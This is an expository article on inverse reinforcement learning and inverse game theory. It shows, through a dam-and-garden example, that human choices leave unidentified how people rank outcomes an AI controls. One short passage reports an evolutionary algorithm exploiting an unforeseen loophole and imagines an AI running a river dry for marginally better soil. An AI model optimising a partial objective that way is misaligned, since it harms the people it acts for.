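# Learning human preferences over outcomes that humans never get to choose between

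## What does it mean to learn preferences over outcomes nobody gets to choose?

Preference learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want, mainly from what they choose. An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs to know how that person ranks the results of its actions. But people only choose among the options open to them, and much of what an AI system might do is not among them.

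A resident keeps a garden below a dam, and each spring an AI system decides how much water the dam releases. The resident sees the release and then plants either on the low ground by the river or on a terrace further up. After a small release the resident chooses the low ground, where the soil stays damp, and after a large one the terrace, where the river can't reach the beds. Someone who watched for long enough could predict the planting perfectly and would know which spot the resident prefers after each release, but would still not know which release the resident wants. A resident who loves a full river and gladly carries tools uphill for the sake of it would plant in exactly the same places as one who dreads high water every year. The AI system has to pick a release, and a choice that pleased one of these residents would be one the other hates.

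### Outcomes, utilities and rewards

An *outcome* is everything that results from what the person does and what the AI system or the rest of the world does. In this example, it is a release together with a planting. The resident's *choice set* contains the options they can actually bring about in a given situation. Once the gates have opened, those options are planting on low ground or on the terrace, both under the release that has already happened. None of the resident's choice sets contains two different releases. The release is an *AI-controlled event*, a part of the outcome that the AI determines and the person cannot affect.

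A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. As the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a utility function in microeconomics may express only the order of these preferences. A "cardinal" utility function also expresses how much more the person values one outcome than another. An AI system generally needs the cardinal kind because it rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to. If releasing more water probably helps the fish but might flood a cellar, the system needs differences in utility to weigh how much better helping the fish would be against how much worse a flooded cellar would be. The absolute level of utility has no meaning, because adding ten to every number leaves every decision unchanged.

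Most real behaviour is a string of decisions, each of which affects the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. At each step the world is in some *state* $s$ (the season, the height of the river, what is already in the ground) and the person takes an *action* $a$. A *transition probability* $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the chance that the next state will be $s'$. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives what the person gains at that step, and a *discount factor* $\beta$ between 0 and 1 shrinks gains that come later, so that with $\beta = 0.9$ a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of the same reward now. The person looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected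 value of

$$r(s_0,a_0) + \beta\, r(s_1,a_1) + \beta^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

as large as possible. The reward function is thus the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function. Researchers write $Q(s,a)$ for the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ now and choosing well afterwards. Planting a fruit tree brings little reward this year and may still have the highest $Q$.

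In this description, the height of the river is part of the state, but nothing the resident plants will change it. A part of the world whose course does not depend on what the person does is an *autonomous state*.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000, when econometricians had already worked for years on nearly the same problem, called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical uses: a labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist studies the treatments that physicians pick, and an engineer records expert helicopter pilots. Each of them has a log of situations and actions that doesn't include the reward.

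Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the method's largest published real-world use. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Because each traveller could have taken another road, the trips showed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

A perfectly consistent maximiser would do the same thing every time the same state came round. People don't, so most work on IRL adds a *noisy choice model*, also called Boltzmann or logit choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

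$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The person nearly always takes the best option when $\sigma$ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very large. Economists usually attribute the noise to passing influences that the person feels but the observer can't see, while computer scientists often assume that the person prefers varied behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts produce the same choice probabilities, so no one could distinguish them by observing behaviour.

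The noise turns out to be useful, because it converts frequencies into strengths of preference. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \sigma \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}.$$

Someone who chooses tea over coffee three mornings in four values tea more by $\sigma \log 3$, or about 1.1 units of noise. Someone who chooses tea 99 times in 100 values it more by about 4.6 units.

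The same equation shows the limit of the method. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Preferences and beliefs produce behaviour, and Rawat and Rust ask whether this mapping can be inverted to give a single answer. It cannot without further restrictions. The data determine only the difference in $Q$ between actions available in the same state, and the equation contains no comparison between two states that the person never gets to choose between.

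Researchers have long known that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists simple cases, such as multiplying every reward by two. An AI system that used the doubled rewards would make the same decisions as before. The ambiguity at the dam, however, can change the AI system's decisions. Adding to the resident's utility an amount that depends only on the release doesn't affect any comparison the resident makes, because the amount is the same for both plantings. But it does affect the AI system's comparison between releases, and a large enough amount can reverse it.

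### Where the problem arises in alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that a preference-based approach dominates the field's theory and practice. In practice, the preferences mostly come from judgements. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, developers train models on rankings and comparisons, or by trial and error with feedback from people or other models. A person who ranks two chatbot answers is judging the system's behaviour, which is different evidence from a choice whose consequences the person has to live with.

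*Ambitious value learning* is the plan that relies most on human choices. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and having an AI system maximise that function. It is ambitious because the system is meant to do better than the people who supplied the data. A system that imitates a demonstrator can at best equal the demonstrator, whereas one that has learned what the demonstrator cares about could in principle pursue it more capably. Doing better will often mean bringing about outcomes that the demonstrator could not, and choices give the least evidence about those outcomes.

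The essay allows unlimited computing power and data, including data from putting a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, to see what they do. A resident who sincerely believed they were operating the dam would soon show which release they wanted. But that simulation gives the resident a new choice to make. Unlimited data of the kind that already exists, such as a longer record of planting, would not settle which release they wanted.

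Many researchers have a narrower aim. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a system that could go on pursuing a person's goals after that person's death with one that learns more immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The ambitious version must extrapolate to unfamiliar domains such as population ethics and unforeseen technologies. According to the essay, most practitioners do not seem to treat it even as a long-term research goal. The narrow version avoids many of these problems, but a system that only releases water from the dam still has to rank releases that the resident never chose between.

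The gap widens as systems become more capable. De Font-Reaulx compares a system that can only pick the next song in a playlist with one whose abilities exceed those of humans. The first needs to represent little more than a person's attitude to songs, and since the person can choose songs too, their choices cover most of what it needs. The second has to predict attitudes to far-fetched catastrophes. Every new thing an AI system can influence adds to the outcomes it must rank, while the options the person can choose between may not grow. De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from the part they were able to show.

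Capable optimisers also tend to find what their designers left out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design an oscillating circuit. It instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines, which its designers had never considered possible. Soares also quotes Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". At the dam, a system that had learned only the value of a good harvest might run the river dry for slightly better soil, because the planting record would contain no evidence against doing so.

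### Lack of control, experience or understanding

A person's behaviour can fail to show how they rank an outcome because they cannot control it, have never encountered it, or cannot understand it. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

The resident has no control over the river. They have lived through releases of every size, know what each does to the river and the cellar, and could probably name their favourite at once. Watching them plant for twenty more years would not reveal it, because they would still never get to choose between two releases. An observer who overlooks this can reach false conclusions about what the resident wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, warn that if we wrongly believe a person could take an action, we may infer that they place a high value on not taking it. An algorithm that wrongly listed "reduce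 the flow" among the resident's options would treat every spring of high water as one the resident had wanted. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, states the general condition that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the opportunities and information people have, and to assumptions about how the world changes and how noisy choice is.

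In practice, people have different degrees of control over an outcome. A resident can try to influence the dam's releases by petitioning its operator, or escape them by selling the house and moving away, and an observer can learn from either action. The pure case is a resident who can only plant, and so can neither influence the releases nor escape them.

Lack of experience can hide a preference even when a person has the control to act on it. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one. A single encounter would supply the evidence. *What is narrow value learning?* suggests that people have not yet developed the criteria by which they would judge truly new situations. If so, there may be no finished preference for an observer to discover.

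As for understanding, suppose the AI system can choose between two release schedules that differ only in how minerals will move through the groundwater over the next century. Even if the resident had a button for each schedule and could press either as often as they liked, their presses would show little about how they rank the consequences, because they could not tell which consequences belong to which button. Giving the resident more control would not help with this, though an explanation might.

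A technology that only an AI system could build may well involve all of these obstacles at once. Lack of control is still worth considering separately, because it remains even for a person who has experienced every possible outcome and fully understands each one.

### Choosing badly is a different problem

A larger literature deals with people whose choices misrepresent what they want. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. They ran IRL on her behaviour with a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, this gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. Using a second model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, never led to that conclusion. Mistaken beliefs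 cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers, so the viewer's early choices are a poor guide to their preferences. They prove that if an observer knows only that a learner's average shortfall from the best option approaches zero over time, the observer can learn which action is best but has no general guarantee of learning the rewards that make it best.

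In all these cases, an observer sees neither the reward function nor the planning process that turns it into behaviour, and has to infer both together. This is the central point of the 2017 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proposes solving the problem by adding assumptions about the reward or the planning process that observation alone cannot supply.

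Alice could have started work on any of the nine days, so her behaviour is evidence about how much she cares about the paper, and an observer who knew exactly how she discounts the future could work it out. The resident could not choose between the releases, so the planting gives an observer no evidence about which release to choose, even if the observer knows for certain that the resident makes no mistakes and also knows the resident's beliefs and discount factor.

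## What do a person's choices reveal when an AI controls part of the outcome?

We cannot determine from the planting record at the dam which release the resident wants, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let $h$ be what the person does and $a$ what the AI system does. (In the sequential models above, $a$ was the person's own action.) An outcome is a pair $(h,a)$, and $U(h,a)$ is the person's utility for it. The AI system acts first, and the person sees $a$ before choosing $h$.

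### The term that cancels

Take any rule $f$ that attaches a number to each of the AI system's actions, and imagine someone else whose utility is $U(h,a)+f(a)$. Once the AI system has acted, this person compares two options $h$ and $h'$ by the difference

$$[U(h,a)+f(a)]-[U(h',a)+f(a)] = U(h,a)-U(h',a),$$

which is exactly the difference that the original person faces. If both people always choose their best option, they do the same thing after every action of the AI system.

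Mistakes don't give them away either. Under the noisy choice model, the person with the extra term picks $h$ with probability

$$P(h|a)=\frac{e^{[U(h,a)+f(a)]/\sigma}}{\sum_{h'}e^{[U(h',a)+f(a)]/\sigma}}=\frac{e^{U(h,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{h'}e^{U(h',a)/\sigma}}.$$

The factor $e^{f(a)/\sigma}$ appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The two people even pick the worse option equally often.

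For noisy choosers, the converse also holds if the observer knows $\sigma$. The log-ratio formula from the previous section converts choice frequencies into differences $U(h,a)-U(h',a)$. If two utility functions agree on all these differences, the gap between the functions is the same for every $h$, so it can depend only on $a$. Unlimited data on noisy choices therefore determine a person's utility except for an *unidentified term* $f(a)$.

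The AI system, however, has to compare its own actions. If the person responds with their best option, an action $a$ is worth

$$V(a)=\max_h U(h,a)+f(a),$$

and $f(a)$ no longer cancels, because it differs from one $a$ to the next. Since $f$ can be anything, each action open to the AI system is the best one under some utility function that fits every choice the person has ever made. Under another function that fits just as well, it is the worst.

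With $m$ actions for the AI system and $n$ options for the person, there are $mn$ utilities. The person's choices fix $n-1$ utility differences after each AI action, or $m(n-1)$ in all, which leaves $m$ numbers undetermined. One of these is the overall level of utility, which has no meaning. The system needs the other $m-1$ to compare its own actions. A system with a thousand possible interventions therefore lacks 999 numbers, and more records of how the person responds to the interventions would not supply any of them.

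### Two residents who plant alike

Suppose Vera and Karl each keep a garden below a dam of this kind. Vera slightly prefers a small release, while Karl loves a full river.

| Release | Planting | Vera's utility | Karl's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | by the river | 6 | 6 |
| small | on the terrace | 4 | 4 |
| large | by the river | 1 | 4 |
| large | on the terrace | 5 | 8 |

Karl's numbers are Vera's with 3 added to both entries for the large release, so $f(\text{small})=0$ and $f(\text{large})=3$. With $\sigma=1$, each plants by the river after a small release with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^4)$, about 88 percent. After a large release, Vera chooses the terrace with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^1)$ and Karl with probability $e^8/(e^8+e^4)$, both about 98 percent.

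This is a realistic amount of noise. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people's precision, the inverse of $\sigma$, was between 4 and 16 on utilities from 0 to 1. Vera's utilities run from 1 to 6, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives a precision of 5.

Vera does better with the small release, which gets her 6 instead of 5, and Karl does better with the large one, which gets him 8 instead of 6. This is still true after allowing for their planting mistakes, when Vera averages about 5.8 with the small release and 4.9 with the large one, and Karl averages about 5.8 and 7.9. An AI system that had only their planting records would have no grounds for treating them differently, so it would be wrong about one of them.

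Software that fits utilities to Vera's record will still return four definite numbers, because it must pick one of the many sets that fit. Suppose an engineer sets the value of planting by the river to zero as a baseline. After a small release, Vera's utilities are then 0 by the river and −2 on the terrace. After a large release, they are 0 and 4, so the large release looks better by 4. If the terrace is the baseline instead, they are 2 and 0 after a small release and −4 and 0 after a large one, so the small release looks better by 2. The engineer's choice of baseline therefore determines which release looks better. Both versions predict Vera's planting equally well, on old and new data, so the usual test of a model's predictions cannot expose the wrong one.

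Even if we knew that every utility lay on a scale from 0 to 10, we couldn't tell which release Vera prefers. Her planting shows that the right spot is worth 2 more than the wrong one after a small release and 4 more after a large one. So the right spot could be worth anything from 2 to 10 after a small release and anything from 4 to 10 after a large one. Such ranges always overlap because they all reach the top of the scale.

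### Who moves first

Game theorists call the situation at the dam a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it and responds. Wu and colleagues studied what a leader, such as a shopping platform setting prices or a defender guarding a site against attack, can learn about the follower's utilities. A follower who never errs reveals only which option is best, and earlier methods for learning from such followers could need exponentially many observations as the game grew. If the follower errs at predictable rates, the leader can also learn how much better the best option is than the others. When the leader has $m$ actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, $m$ well-chosen strategies are enough to recover the follower's utilities, except for one undetermined constant for each of the leader's actions.

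That free amount is $f(a)$ again. Wu and colleagues call a utility table with such shifts "just as good as the ground-truth payoff matrix" in their setting, and this is true for their leaders. A leader such as a shopping platform maximises its own profit, which it already knows, and needs the shoppers' utilities only to predict what they will buy. But an AI system that acts for Vera has her utility as its objective, so a shift that makes no difference to the platform can reverse the system's decision.

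Suppose instead that Vera has to plant before she learns the release, and the AI system sets the gates without seeing her beds. She has a forecast that gives a large release probability $p$. Planting by the river is worth $6-5p$ to her on average and planting on the terrace $4+p$, so she moves to the terrace once $p$ passes one third. Karl's values are $6-2p$ and $4+4p$, and he also moves at one third, because his love of a full river adds $3p$ to both. Forecasts do add information about people who never make mistakes. If Vera always planted in the better spot after seeing the release, her choices would show only which spot was better. With a forecast, the point at which she switches also shows that the right spot matters twice as much to her after a large release as after a small one, but it doesn't show which release she wants.

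The third possibility is that the residents plant first and the AI system responds. If it sets the gates the same way wherever they plant, nothing changes. But suppose it makes a small release when the beds are by the river and a large one when they are on the terrace, and both residents know this. Choosing where to plant now also means choosing the release. Vera compares 6 with 5 and plants by the river 73 percent of the time. Karl compares 6 with 8 and plants there 12 percent of the time.

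The two now behave differently for the first time. Their earlier planting choices fixed the difference in utility between the two spots under each release. The new choices add the one missing comparison, between a small-release outcome and a large-release outcome, so all four utilities are now determined up to a shared constant that doesn't matter.

One formula covers every order of moves. Let $q(a|h)$ be the probability that the person attaches to the AI system's action $a$ if they themselves do $h$. The unidentified term then adds

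$$\sum_a q(a|h)\,f(a)$$

to the value of option $h$. When $q$ doesn't vary with $h$, the sum is the same for every option and cancels, as it did when the residents planted after the release or at the same time. The term can affect a choice only if the person believes that their own action changes what the AI system does. A resident who has no idea that the system adapts to planting will plant as though it didn't, and the record will be as uninformative as before.

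This kind of influence may also reveal too little about residents' preferences. With two places to plant, each response rule yields only one comparison. If the dam has ten possible releases, nine numbers are missing, so residents would have to plant under at least nine different rules to reveal them. Letting residents pay to change the release, for example, would link their choices to it more directly. Repeated seasons can also create this link if this year's planting affects next year's water.

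### The same result in game theory

Game theorists came to this ambiguity through another question, which is when two games with different payoffs lead to the same play. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, compare several answers. The strictest, which they name after von Neumann and Morgenstern, requires each player's payoffs in one game to equal a positive constant times the payoffs in the other, plus a function of what the opponents do. For a person facing an AI system this reads

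$$U'(h,a)=w\,U(h,a)+f(a),\qquad w>0.$$

Players in two such games have the same best options under every belief about their opponents.

Players who always choose the best option can behave identically even when this equation fails. Morris and Ui give an example with three options whose payoffs depend on which of three actions the opponent takes. Option 1 pays $x$, $-x$ or $-2x$, option 2 always pays 0, and option 3 pays $-2y$, $-y$ or $y$. At most one of options 1 and 3 can beat option 2, so the player never has to weigh them against each other. The best option is therefore the same for all positive $x$ and $y$, and an observer could not tell whether the stakes in option 1 were a tenth or ten times those in option 3. Noisy players would reveal the relative stakes, because they sometimes pick worse options at rates that depend on the stakes, but they would still not reveal $f(a)$.

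Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, study rules that use a formula to change a player's payoff in each outcome. The formula may differ between outcomes, but its only input is the payoff it replaces. They prove that such a rule preserves the players' best responses in every game if and only if it multiplies all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adds an amount that depends only on what the opponents do. For instance, paying a player ten dollars more whenever the opponent uses a particular strategy gives the player no reason to act differently.

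The proof starts from a game in which a player gets the same payoff whatever happens. All of the player's options tie, and they must still tie after the rule is applied, so the rule must treat all of the player's own options alike. Further steps show that equal increases in payoff must remain equal, regardless of the starting payoff or what the opponents do, so the only possibilities are straight lines with the same slope.

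The theorem concerns changes that preserve best responses in every game. A particular game can allow other changes, as in an example due to Liu that Tewolde and Conitzer discuss. A player has three options that pay 6 or 0, 0 or 6, and a steady 4, depending on which of two actions the opponent takes. Replacing "0 or 6" with "2 or 5" doesn't change the best response to any belief, although no rule of the permitted family turns one game into the other. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much the choices in a given situation can leave unrevealed. It does guarantee that no other game of this type will reveal a shift by $f(a)$, because the players in all of these games don't influence one another's moves.

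This shift is called the "nonstrategic" part of a game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits every finite game into three parts: a "potential" part, which captures interests that the players share; a "harmonic" part, which captures conflict of the kind found in rock-paper-scissors; and the nonstrategic part, in which a player's payoff depends only on the other players' strategies (*Decomposition of games*, 2019). The nonstrategic part does not affect the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of actions from which no player could gain by changing their own action alone, but it strongly affects how good those equilibria are for the players. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing the nonstrategic part alone can turn any game into one where the equilibria without randomisation are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes, those that leave no way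 to make one player better off without making another worse off.

The prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individual interest harms everyone, shows that players' choices may not reveal even which outcome is best for both. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates leaves that gain unchanged, so both still defect. But mutual cooperation now gives each player −1, mutual defection gives 1, and the mixed outcomes give 0, which makes mutual defection the best result for both. Someone who watched two people defect every round could not tell whether both would be better off cooperating or already had their best outcome.

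### What inverse game theory can recover

Inverse game theory tries to infer payoffs from observed play, and some of its newest methods estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit instead of a single answer. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two players who keep to one Nash equilibrium, exact or approximate, while an observer sees only their actions. All-zero payoffs are always in the set, since players with nothing at stake may do anything. Adding a term $f(a)$ that doesn't depend on a player's own action also keeps that player's payoffs in the set, provided they stay within the model's bounds, because the conditions for membership only compare a player's own options with one another.

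Even this more modest target can be out of reach when the equilibrium is exact. If a player never uses an option, it may be just as good as the others or far worse. If the player uses it once in a million rounds, an exact equilibrium requires it to be precisely as good as the others. Telling these cases apart takes an enormous sample, and making the option rarer still pushes the requirement up without limit. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action that a player uses at all. Once the observer has seen all of these actions, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to

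$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of options each player has, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. If the players are only roughly in equilibrium, each forgoing a gain of at most $\alpha$, the observer can do without the minimum probability, but the required number grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. All of this assumes that the players' strategies stay fixed, and Barbara and colleagues leave players who are still learning the game to future work.

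The extra observations make the edges of the set more precise but don't shrink it to a point. For the gardens below the dam, the same approach would give a set containing both Vera's utilities and Karl's, however many seasons went by.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, do obtain unique payoffs, under much stronger assumptions. They assume that players choose noisily, with a known level of noise, and that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. They also assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of $d$ known features of the outcome. With $m$ options for one player and $n$ for the other, the observed frequencies give $m+n-2$ linear equations for the $d$ weights. The weights are unique exactly when $d$ of these equations are independent. Otherwise the method returns a region that contains, with high probability, all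 the weights that fit.

The zero-sum assumption gets around the unidentified term because a single payoff table then describes both players, with opposite signs. The opponent chooses between the events that the player cannot control, and since the opponent wants whatever the player doesn't, those choices reveal how the player ranks those events. At the dam, this would work if the AI system were Vera's well-informed enemy and made large releases because she disliked them. A system that is still trying to find out what Vera wants cannot learn it from its own releases.

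Getting a unique answer also depends heavily on the features, since two players with ten options each have a table of 100 payoffs but only 18 equations. A feature that depends only on the opponent's action drops out of the equations that come from a player's own choices, because those equations contain only differences between the player's options. The height of the river is such a feature for Vera. A modeller who left it out might get a unique answer from her planting, but only by assuming in advance that she doesn't care about the river for its own sake.

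Liao and colleagues also take the noise level as given. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) builds on their 2025 work but drops that assumption. Choice frequencies depend only on the ratio of payoffs to noise, so a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. To separate payoffs from noise, Virk and colleagues assume a fixed overall size for the payoff weights. When they deliberately set that size wrong by up to a factor of ten, their method still recovered the relative weights well. For an AI system that serves one person, an unknown scale is one of the harmless ambiguities.

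People also rarely play an exact equilibrium. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) score each candidate set of utilities by the total amount the players could have gained by each changing only their own action, and look for the candidate with the lowest score. In a model of firms that compete over how much to produce, their estimates stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an older family of methods gave degenerate estimates. The score depends only on comparisons between a player's own options, so adding any $f(a)$ to that player's utility doesn't change the score.

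## What do the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning say can be recovered?

The unidentified term $f(a)$ came from a single decision, in which the resident saw the release and then planted. Real gardeners plan ahead. A fruit tree takes up a bed for years before it bears, so someone who plants one shows that they value later harvests. But the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning show that even a long record of such planning can't reveal how people rank events they can't influence. The theorems also show exactly how much remains unidentified when people do have influence.

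### Rewards that explain any behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. These always include every constant reward, such as zero everywhere, because under a constant reward no action is better than the one the person took.

Ng and Russell worked with rewards that depend only on the state. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if the person keeps to the observed policy. The observed action $a^*$ is then optimal exactly when

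$$\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every alternative $a$. The reward of the current state has dropped out, because the person receives it whatever they do. An action is evidence only through the states it leads to. If two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, the two sides are equal under every reward function, and the person's choice between them tells us nothing.

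To get a single answer, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function that made the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it only picks among explanations and adds no evidence about the person.

### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour is so important that it has its own name. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, starts from any function $\Phi$ that attaches a number to each state, and replaces the reward $r$ by

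$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[\Phi(s')\,|\,s,a] - \Phi(s).$$

Here $E[\Phi(s')|s,a]$ is the average of $\Phi$ over the states that action $a$ may lead to.

Suppose two gardeners each have a house and a garden. Every day they either stay or walk to the other place. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the second gardener's rewards are the first's after shaping with $\Phi(\text{house})=0$ and $\Phi(\text{garden})=10$.

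| Action | First gardener | Second gardener |
|---|---|---|
| stay at the house | 0 | 0 |
| walk to the garden | −1 | 8 |
| stay in the garden | 2 | 1 |
| walk back to the house | −1 | −11 |

The first finds walking a small chore and enjoys the garden. The second loves the walk there, dreads the walk back, and likes the garden only a little. Both go to the garden and stay there. Starting from the house, this plan is worth $-1+0.9\times 20=17$ to the first and $8+0.9\times 10=17$ to the second, while staying at the house forever is worth 0 to both.

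The agreement is no accident. Over a whole sequence of states, shaping adds

$$[\beta\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\beta[\beta\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots$$

and each $\Phi$ after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the person starts and not on what they do. Every plan open to them gains or loses the same amount, so noisy choosers don't give themselves away either.

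Suppose an AI system can decide where the gardeners wake up. The first should wake up in the garden, which is worth 20 to them, while the house is worth only 17. The second also values the house at 17 but the garden at only 10, and if they woke up in the garden they would miss a walk they would have loved. The gardeners' daily choices can't show which of them the system is dealing with.

### All the rewards that fit a noisy chooser

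Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits a given noisy policy. With $\sigma$ for the amount of noise and $\beta$ for the discount factor, as before, their formula is

$$r(s,a) = \sigma\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta\,E[v(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

The first term comes from the data and is close to zero for an action the person nearly always takes and strongly negative for one they rarely take. The second, $v(s)$, is the total value of being in state $s$, including everything that follows. The third is the part of an action's value that comes from the states it leads to, and subtracting it leaves the immediate reward.

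Under noisy choice, the log-frequency of an action times $\sigma$ equals $Q(s,a)-v(s)$, the action's value minus the value of the state as a whole. $Q(s,a)$ is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

Surprisingly, $v$ can be any function. To prove this, Cao and colleagues pick an arbitrary $v$, build $r$ from the formula, and ask what value function a person with that reward would have. They take the difference between that value function and the chosen $v$, divided by $\sigma$, and show that its smallest value across states is at least $\beta$ times itself, while its largest is at most $\beta$ times itself. Since $\beta$ is below 1, the smallest value can't be negative and the largest can't be positive. The difference is therefore zero in every state, and a person with this reward behaves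 exactly as observed.

Counting gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The choice frequencies add up to one in each state, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. In the one-step case, the same count left one free number for each action of the AI system.

Two reward functions from this family differ only in their $v$, so they differ by potential shaping. If we know a noisy chooser's discount factor and noise level, and the environment stays the same, their choices therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping. The ambiguity is larger for people who never make mistakes, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything they choose.

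Many practical methods do not leave $v$ free. Cao and colleagues observe that the popular maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, which amounts to making $v$ constant. At the dam, a constant $v$ means that the resident values a spring with a full river exactly as much as one with a low river.

### Autonomous states

The formula covers autonomous states, such as the height of the river, as a special case. Split the state into two parts, $s=(x,z)$. The resident can influence $x$, which might be the condition of the soil. The river level $z$ is autonomous, so the chance of the next level $z'$ depends on $z$ alone. Let $g(z)$ be any amount that depends only on the river, and let

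$$G(z) = g(z) + \beta\,E[G(z')\,|\,z]$$

be the total discounted amount of $g$ that the resident can expect from now on. If we replace $v$ in the formula by $v+G$, the reward changes by

$$G(z)-\beta\,E[G(z')\,|\,z,a] = G(z)-\beta\,E[G(z')\,|\,z] = g(z).$$

The action $a$ disappears in the first step because the resident's actions don't affect the river. Adding $g(z)$ to the reward therefore adds $G(z)$ to $Q$ for every action in a state. The differences in $Q$ between actions stay the same, so this is one of the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour.

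Vera's and Karl's utilities differed by 3 under a large release. Suppose the river keeps last year's level four times in five, and the discount factor is 0.9. Solving for $G$ shows that Karl's expected total discounted utility is higher than Vera's by about 18.3 if the river is high now and by about 11.7 if it is low. The difference is the same whatever they plant, so they still plant alike.

Once an AI system steers $z$, the expectation of $G(z')$ depends on what the system does, so $g$ no longer drops out. If Vera always plants in the better spot, a policy of always making small releases is worth 60 to her, and one of always making large releases is worth 50. For Karl, the totals are 60 and 80. The amount $g(z)$ therefore determines that small releases are best for Vera and large ones for Karl, although it never affected what either of them did.

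The derivation covers only the part of the reward that depends on the river alone, and it requires $z$ to be autonomous. If the resident's irrigation lowered the river, for example, their actions would change the odds of $z'$ and could reveal something about $g$.

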